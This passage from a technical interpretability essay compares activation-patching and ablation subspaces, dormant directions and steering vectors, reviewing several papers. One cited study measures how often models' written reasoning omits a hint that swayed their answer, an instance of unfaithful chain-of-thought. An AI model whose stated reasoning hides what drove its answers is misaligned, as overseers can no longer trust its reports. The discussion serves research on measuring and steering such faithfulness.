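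Whole-state patching is also a suitable reference only for pairs where the expected answer is the source's own answer. On *RAVEL*, replacing the whole state also transfers the attributes that should stay the same, so its low score there can't be used to judge whether the site carries the targeted attribute.

### Activations that no input produces

A patch that moves the state along a dormant direction produces an activation that ordinary inputs do not. Grant and colleagues found that interventions commonly produce such activations. They compared natural states with the results of three interventions: adding a difference of means, replacing states with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, and patching with Boundless DAS, a version of DAS that also learns the size of the subspace. In each case, the altered states differed more from natural states than natural states differed from each other.

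Some of these departures are harmless because later layers respond the same way. Others activate parts of the network that ordinary inputs leave inactive. Grant and colleagues build a small example with four state coordinates and three later units, each of which outputs zero when its input is negative. The network outputs class A if any unit is active. Natural states of class A activate only the first or second unit, and those of class B activate none.

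Adding the difference between the two class averages makes the network classify both class B states as class A, as intended. But it changes one of them, (0, 0, 1, 0), to (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which activates only the third unit. No natural state of either class does this, so the intervention's success is no evidence of how the network recognises class A.

Such a change can also go unnoticed until the context changes. In an extended version of the network, the same altered state makes the network output class A when a context value is below 0.75, but an unrelated class C when that value is between 0.75 and 1. A natural state would not produce class C in that range. An intervention that works on every test prompt could therefore have side effects on other prompts.

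Grant and colleagues reduced the problem by adding a loss term that pulls each patched state towards the average of natural states with the intended values. In a seven-billion-parameter language model, giving this term a small weight brought patched states closer to natural ones without lowering IIA. In a synthetic task, training only on closeness to natural states also improved transfer to classes outside the training set. They caution that hidden pathways may still be active even when patched states are closer to natural ones.

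### Does ablation have the same fault?

Ablation can produce the same false positives. In the copying network, zero ablation along the illusory direction turns (x, 0, x) into (x/2, −x/2, x), so the output is 0 for every input. Zeroing the third coordinate also gives 0. The illusory direction therefore passes both halves of the cross-application table, although it does not contain the coordinate that carries the number.

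Zero ablation can also move a state further than patching. Patching along one direction never moves the state further than replacing the whole state would, whereas the size of a zero ablation depends on how far the state is from zero. In the two-coordinate example, the states of the two sentences are 1 apart. Patching moves the base state by 0.92 along the direction selected for patching, while zero ablation moves it by 1.99 along the direction selected for ablation.

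In the small network of Grant and colleagues, setting a coordinate to zero can activate a hidden pathway. The third coordinate is 1 in every natural state, and setting it to zero in either class A state activates the third unit. Mean ablation would leave this coordinate at 1, but it can also produce values that no input produces, as the theory showed.

The closest evidence from a real model comes from Makelov and colleagues' work on editing facts. They approximated an existing method of editing GPT-2 XL's weights by subtracting (vᵀh)v from an MLP's hidden activations h. This would be zero ablation if v had length one, but they let its length vary. In layers 20 to 35, the subtraction closely matched the weight edits. When they removed the null-space part of v, almost none of the effect remained. An edit that only subtracts from the state can therefore also depend on a disconnected part. A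 true ablation, with v fixed at length one, would have a weaker effect.

Tanyel and Ayvaz did not test a reference for ablation, but an obvious candidate is replacing the whole state with the same constant. As with patching, first-order effects add up over orthogonal parts. If removing one direction does more damage than replacing the entire activation with its mean, the ablation search has the same kind of excess. This reference is weaker for zero ablation in the residual stream, because zeroing the whole state removes everything the model has computed at that position. Ablating almost any subspace will do less damage than that, so a ratio below one is weak evidence against such an excess. Using the mean over balanced agreement sentences avoids this problem.

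### Checks to make before comparing angles

The site should pass the whole-state test before either search begins. If replacing the subject's entire state does not change the verb, a patching search at that position can succeed only by a route the network does not normally use. The angle between the resulting B and any other subspace then reflects which route the search happened to find. In an MLP, the null-space test should also precede the searches.

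If the site passes, the next step is to compare the effect of patching B with the effect of patching the whole state. If B's effect is clearly larger, the objective has probably tilted B towards the output gradient. As the theory showed, this tilt can put B about 40° from a direction found by erasure (an overlap score of 0.59) even if there is just one variable. The tilt would not explain such an angle if A comes from a mean-ablation search that maximises damage on the same sentences, because A should then have the same tilt.

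A researcher can test this explanation by retraining B to match the effect of patching the whole state. Many directions can meet that target, so the angle between A and the retrained B has to be compared with the angle between refits. The difference of means at the same site is a useful second reference because it has a unique solution. If A lies 40° from the original B but within the noise floor of the difference of means, the gap most likely comes from the patching objective. If A also differs from the difference of means and from the retrained subspaces by more than refits differ from one another, and A's effect passes the corresponding check for ablation, a second variable is a serious possibility.

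## Steering with each subspace

Steering adds a fixed vector to the model's state while it generates text, so unlike patching, it needs no source input. A researcher can derive one vector from the ablation-found subspace A and another from the patching-found subspace B, then compare their effects on the generated text. This test is close to practical use, but two unrelated subspaces can easily pass it because each vector only has to push the output in the right direction.

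### From a subspace to a vector

A subspace has no sign or length, since the span of p is also the span of −p. For subject number, projecting the difference between the average plural and singular states onto the subspace settles both:

v = PPᵀ(μ_plural − μ_singular)

The vector v is the average change that patching makes when the base is singular and the source is plural, so adding v once corresponds to an average patch. The formula gives a single vector even when the subspace has several dimensions, and it ignores any direction along which the two averages are equal. Steering differs from patching mainly in adding the same amount to every state. It pushes a state that is already plural past the usual plural value, whereas patching in another plural value would hardly change it.

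Steering vectors built from principal components or classifier weights need more care. Principal components also have arbitrary signs. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) orients them so that the projections are non-negative, then rescales the combined vector to the length of the difference of means. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) notes that the first principal component is the direction of greatest variance, which may not be the direction from one class to the other. It also shows that a classifier's weights can have roughly the right direction but be much too short to move a state from one class to the other.

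If the projected difference is close to zero, the subspace contains little that distinguishes singular from plural on average. This could happen with A if the ablation search found a value that the model needs for every sentence. Scaling the projected difference to length one would then mostly amplify noise and hide the problem.

The choice of vector length can reverse which subspace steers more strongly. In the two-coordinate example from the theory, adding the projected difference is the same as patching, so B's vector raises z, the log odds of "are" over "is", almost twice as much as A's. When the two vectors have equal length, A's raises z slightly more.

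We can also multiply A's vector by 1.8, so that both vectors raise z by 1.21. A's vector then adds 0.44 to the first coordinate, which carries subject number, and 0.77 to the second. B's vector adds 0.85 and 0.35 to the same coordinates. The two vectors have identical effects on the output, but most of A's effect comes from the second coordinate, which carries no information about number.

Steering should add both vectors at the same layer and token positions. A direction found at the subject's position may not control grammatical number at the tokens the model generates later, so it is best to steer at the subject alone before adding the vector at every generated token.

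### Dose-response curves and side effects

A dose-response curve plots the average effect against the strength α, the number by which the researcher multiplies the vector. For small α the effect is

α vᵀE[w]

where E[w] is the average output gradient. Only the part of v along this gradient counts. In a state with 768 entries, the vectors with a given initial slope form a 767-dimensional set, so equal slopes say very little about whether two vectors are alike. The rest of the curve is more informative, because it shows where the effect levels off and when the text starts to deteriorate.

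Side effects are easiest to compare at steering strengths where both vectors have the same effect on the target. When steering subject number, one could measure how often tense changes, as the Iso score does for patching, and how much worse the model predicts unrelated text.

Nguyen, Cox and colleagues compared several constructions in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. They gave three models multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong option, such as an appeal to the opinion of a Stanford professor, and measured how often the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint. They built a vector for this behaviour in four ways:

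- the difference between average activations on the model's own responses that did and did not mention the hint
- the same difference on responses written from templates
- a vector optimised by gradient descent to make responses that mention the hint more likely
- a vector optimised towards one fixed text, in which the model resolves to consider the hints in the problem

The four vectors were scaled to equal length and added at every generated token, in the layer where a probe best predicted whether the response would mention the hint. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, they raised Gemma-3 12B's rate of mentioning the hint by 0.24 to 0.28. Yet the optimised vectors were nearly orthogonal to the mean-difference vectors (absolute cosine at most 0.04).

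The two findings come from different settings, so they don't show that orthogonal vectors had the same effect. The cosines come from GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, where the first vector raised the rate by only 0.06 in Gemma-3 12B, with a 90% interval that includes zero, and by 0.02 and 0.05 in the two smaller models. The vectors also acted at different layers of Gemma-3 12B, layer 15 for GPQA and layer 10 for MMLU. The optimised MMLU vectors may well be orthogonal to the mean differences too, since the procedure was the same, but Nguyen and colleagues report no cosines for them.

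Noise in the optimisation is unlikely to explain cosines this small, although *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) did find that retraining a steering vector with another seed gave quite different directions. If both methods were estimating the same direction and the mean difference had no noise, we would expect a cosine of √0.05 ≈ 0.22 between their estimates, even if two refits of the steering vector had a cosine of only 0.05 with each other.

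A systematic difference is more plausible. To first order, adding a vector v changes the output by vᵀw, where w is the output gradient. This effect does not depend on the difference Δ between the two inputs. Optimising v therefore moves it towards w, while a difference of means estimates Δ. If w and Δ are nearly orthogonal, the two resulting vectors are too. Two methods that both describe the data agree much more closely. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), the vectors from difference of means and logistic regression had an average cosine of 0.94 to 0.99 in three of four combinations of model and trait, and 0.80 in the fourth.

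However, at equal length, a vector with a cosine of 0.04 to the gradient should have only 4% of the first-order effect of one that follows the gradient exactly. If their effects are similar, the first-order formula no longer applies at these strengths. The strengths Nguyen and colleagues tested are consistent with this. The table shows their results for the first vector and the Stanford hint in Gemma-3 12B, with 90% intervals. BBH is a collection of reasoning tasks.

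| Benchmark | Layer | Change at α = 2.5 | Change at α = 5 | Change at α = 7.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 10 | +0.28 ± 0.06 | +0.26 ± 0.07 | +0.28 ± 0.06 |
| BBH | 3 | +0.07 ± 0.05 | +0.10 ± 0.05 | +0.09 ± 0.05 |
| GPQA | 15 | +0.04 ± 0.07 | +0.06 ± 0.09 | +0.04 ± 0.08 |

Tripling the steering strength made no clear difference. On such a plateau, two vectors can have equal effects even if one reaches the plateau at a tenth of the other's strength. Testing strengths well below 2.5 would show whether the vectors are equally potent.

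The first vector had modest side effects. Accuracy fell by 0.07 on MMLU, the largest drop on any benchmark, and the share of looping or incoherent responses on GPQA rose by 0.02 to 0.03 on average. These figures do not cover the optimised vectors, which could do more damage for the same effect.

The size of a steering effect may also depend more on the test setting than on the vector. Nguyen and colleagues tested each mean-difference vector on hints and benchmarks that they had not used to build it. Its effect in a new setting correlated strongly with the effect of the vector built for that setting (0.87 across hints and 0.97 across benchmarks), but only weakly with its effect in its own setting (0.11 and 0.22). The first two correlations are inflated because both effects were measured on the same test items. On separate items they fell to 0.41 and 0.75, though with half as much data. If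 A and B have equal effects on one set of prompts, this may only reflect how easily steering changes the behaviour on those prompts.

### Which prompts move

An average effect combines prompts that move in the intended direction with prompts that move the other way. On GPQA, the first vector made 22% of responses start mentioning the hint and 16% stop mentioning it. More than a third of the responses changed, but the net gain was only six points. On MMLU, 29% started and only 3% stopped. Steering with a random vector of the same length would show how many responses change just from disturbing the model.

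Two vectors with the same average effect could act on different prompts. Suppose A's vector raises z by 2 on statements and has no effect on questions, and B's vector does the reverse. In a test set with equal numbers of each, both raise z by 1 on average, and their average effects can match at every steering strength, even though their effects on individual sentences have a correlation of −1. Nguyen and colleagues compared the four constructions by their net effects, which would not reveal this difference.

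Braun (2025) compared individual prompts in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. Braun used 36 sets of two-option questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality, and built seven vectors for each set from training prompts in different formats. Some prompts included an instruction or worked examples, and some already contained the answer. The vectors for the same behaviour had cosines between 0.07 and 0.86, but their average effects in Llama 2 7B Chat were similar. They also tended to work well on the same sets of questions, with correlations above 0.8 for many pairs of formats.

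On individual questions, the correlations were much weaker and some were negative. For every format, steering moved 29% to 43% of the questions in the wrong direction. So vectors that looked interchangeable on average often affected different questions.

Sampling noise is probably not the main reason for the difference, at least for the two formats that gave an instruction and left the answer out. In those formats, vectors built from small subsets already had cosines above 0.9 with the full vector. Part of the difference may come from the token position of the activations. Braun notes that a model needs different information when it is about to write an answer than when it has just written one. A comparison of A and B should therefore use the same token position for both, and report the per-prompt correlation between A and B next to the correlation between two refits of each.

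### The null-space argument

A mathematical argument suggests that even perfect agreement on every prompt would not identify a direction. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, let J be the matrix of derivatives of the model's output scores with respect to the state. To first order, steering with v changes the scores by αJv. If v₀ is in the null space of J, so that Jv₀ = 0, then

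J(v + v₀) = Jv

and v + v₀ has the same effect as v. If J has a null space at all, infinitely many vectors are therefore equivalent, and more prompts help only if they shrink the null space that all of them share.

The argument is especially strong when the researcher measures only one score. J then has a single row, the gradient wᵀ, and every vector orthogonal to w is in its null space. In the two-coordinate example, w = (1, 1), so v₀ = (−1, 1) has no effect on z. Adding v₀ to v = (1, 0) gives (0, 1). Both (1, 0) and (0, 1) raise z by 1, although they are orthogonal and only the first coordinate carries subject number.

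The size of the null space for the full set of output scores has to be measured. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated it from the covariance of the states on 200 prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B, they counted 57 to 63 dimensions with appreciable variance, out of 4,096, and treated the rest as having no effect on the output. This method would wrongly count a dormant direction as part of the null space, because the covariance measures how much the states vary along a direction, not whether later layers respond to it. Also, 200 states can vary along at most 199 dimensions around their mean. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not check whether the two null spaces coincide.

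In their main experiment, they added a random orthogonal vector to v and compared steering with v to steering with the sum. They did this for five traits, such as formality and politeness, in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, and scored the outputs with trained classifiers. The average difference was about 0.12 standard deviations in one model and 0.13 in the other. They treat anything below 0.2 as negligible.

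This shows that a random addition does little to the trait, which is unsurprising in a space with thousands of dimensions. It doesn't show that a different vector can replace v, because the sum still contains v. The addition was also not in the null space. When Venkatesh and Kurapath made it as long as v and measured the next-token scores directly, it changed them by 54% to 105% as much as v did. Most of that change didn't affect the classifiers' trait scores.

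They emphasise that adding the orthogonal vector changed the scores only 0.47 to 0.73 times as much as replacing v with a random vector did. But a replacement both removes v and adds another vector. If these two changes have effects on the output scores that are at right angles, with sizes a and b, their combined effect has size √(a² + b²). For formality in Llama, v changed the scores by 119 and the orthogonal vector by 64, so the formula predicts 135 for the replacement, and the measured value was 137. The formula predicts all ten measurements to within 15%. Ratios below one would therefore appear even without a null space.

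The second experiment is closer to a comparison of A and B. Venkatesh and Kurapath built one vector as a difference of means and another as the first principal component of the states. The cosines between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, but the trait scores never differed by more than 0.25 standard deviations.

A small measured difference does not prove that two vectors are equally effective. With 100 outputs per vector (the number of test prompts in the first experiment), the standard error of the difference is about 0.14, so even a measured difference of zero would be compatible with a true difference of up to 0.28 in either direction. (Comparing outputs in pairs on the same prompts can reduce this uncertainty.) Showing with 80% probability that two equally effective vectors differ by less than 0.2 would take roughly 430 outputs per vector.

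Two vectors can also produce similar scores because both have weak effects. Suppose the first vector raises a trait score by 0.04, the second has no effect, and the scores have a standard deviation of 0.25. The difference is 0.16 standard deviations, which counts as negligible even though only the first vector works. Weak effects may explain the result for sentiment in Llama, where the two vectors had a cosine of −0.54 but the scores differed by only 0.19. If the first vector strongly raised sentiment, we would expect a vector that points partly the opposite way to raise it much less or lower it.

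Venkatesh and Kurapath say that their vectors reliably shifted behaviour, and they plot the trait scores at several strengths. But they don't report an effect size for either vector against no steering, so it is unclear how large an effect there was to compare. In another test, the perturbed and original vectors produced scores about 0.7 standard deviations apart for truthfulness and agreeableness. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to noisier classifiers, but noise in the scores would normally make a standardised difference smaller.

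A better design would first show that each vector changes the score on its own, then report the difference between their effects as a fraction of the first vector's effect, with a confidence interval. The null-space argument doesn't depend on these experiments, and it is hard to dispute for a single score.

### Steering within a patching-found subspace

A subspace with several dimensions contains many possible steering vectors, and the best one may depend on the prompt. Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, train a small controller to choose it. They begin with a variant of DAS that trains the subspace so that patching it makes the base run reproduce the source run's probabilities for a list of possible answers, such as the four options of a multiple-choice question. Once the probabilities match, a larger effect no longer lowers the loss, which removes the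 pressure that tilts ordinary DAS towards the output gradient.

On science questions, patching this subspace in Gemma-2-2B transferred the model's own answer in 94.8% of pairs. When the source run had answered wrongly, patching transferred that wrong answer in 85.9% of pairs, compared with 72.1% for a subspace trained on the correct answers. CDAS, a method by Bao and colleagues (2026), likewise combines interchange interventions with distribution matching, and uses them for steering.

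To steer the model, the controller multiplies the gap between the requested and current log odds by a trained matrix to get a change in the subspace's coordinates. If the model's probabilities already match the requested ones, the change is zero. Muratore and Mathis also cap the length of the change at a high percentile of the changes that patching makes at that site. This limit is sensible for any steering vector because it keeps the intervention within the range of ordinary differences between prompts.

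They tested whether the controller could make the model behave as though the right answer were at a chosen position. When they trained the subspace and the controller together, it succeeded in 94.8% of requests. They also trained controllers for fixed subspaces of the same size:

| Subspace | Requests fulfilled |
|---|---|
| Trained together with the controller | 94.8% |
| Leading principal components | 83.9% |
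| DAS | 81.7% |
| Random | 34.2% |

The principal components did slightly better than DAS, although they are computed only from the variance of the states. Steering success can therefore rule out a random subspace but can't identify the one that a patching search would select. A trained controller can also use a dormant direction if the subspace contains one. Using a separate controller for each of A and B would show how much control each subspace permits, which is a weaker property than carrying the variable.

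The difference between control and transfer is clearer in a second task, two-digit addition. The controller changed whether the answer included a carry in 63.7% of requests, where chance is 50%. Patching from real prompts, in a subspace trained only for patching, reached 50.8%. Steering can therefore work to a limited extent at a site where patching does not.

### Comparing the later activations

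Different vectors can have similar effects because later layers turn them into similar states. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) found that vectors from three methods, with cosines of 0.10 to 0.42 between them, acted through largely interchangeable later circuits that overlapped by about 90%. Such convergence could occur whether two subspaces hold copies of one variable or different variables that influence the same decision. For example, the number of the latest noun and the number of the subject could both feed the component that selects "are".

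The later activations provide more evidence than the output because they have thousands of entries instead of one score. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) used them to compare vectors trained at different layers to improve a model's reasoning. It averaged the shift that each vector caused in the final layer. These average shifts had cosines of at least 0.75 with each other, except for the shift from the vector added in the last layer, whose cosine with the others was about 0.21. But further analysis in the paper suggested that vectors at different layers rely on different mechanisms. Similarity in the last layer is weak evidence of a shared mechanism because any two vectors that change the output in the same way must produce related states there.

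For A and B, the comparison should therefore cover every layer between the intervention and the output, and should use individual sentences as well as averages. It could proceed as follows:

1. Choose strengths at which both vectors have the same average effect on z.
2. For each held-out sentence, subtract the unsteered state from the steered state at each later layer and position.
3. At positions where the vector was added, subtract the vector as well.
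4. Compare the resulting shifts for A and B by cosine and by length.
5. Repeat the comparison with refits of A and B, and with random vectors of the same length.

The third step matters because the residual stream carries the added vector forward unchanged. Suppose the two added vectors are orthogonal unit vectors, and later layers respond to each by adding the same third unit vector, orthogonal to both. The raw shifts have a cosine of only 0.5, even though the later layers responded identically. Subtracting the added vectors raises the cosine to 1.

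Comparing the effects of A and B with those of a natural edit makes the test even stronger. Changing "author" to "authors" in the sentence shifts activations in the later layers without any intervention. If steering with A and steering with B both reproduce this shift well before the output, they probably engage the computation the network uses for number. If their effects match each other but not the natural shift, A and B may share a shortcut, such as a dormant direction. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) made a similar comparison by measuring how closely steered activations matched those produced by an instruction in the prompt. Some methods came close to the prompted activations even though their vectors had low cosine similarity with each other.

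Even if steering with A and steering with B produce matching later activations, A and B may be separate copies that the same component reads. Steering with A can also change B's value unless the two are representationally independent. Removing one subspace while steering with the other, as in the removal tests, can help distinguish these cases.

It also helps to test words other than the one used in the search. A vector for subject number should turn "is" into "are", "was" into "were" and "admires" into "admire", and it should affect a later "themselves". A vector that only raises the score of "are" would pass the original test but fail the others. If A's vector changes all of these words and B's changes only "are", they do not capture the same variable, even if their original dose-response curves agree closely.
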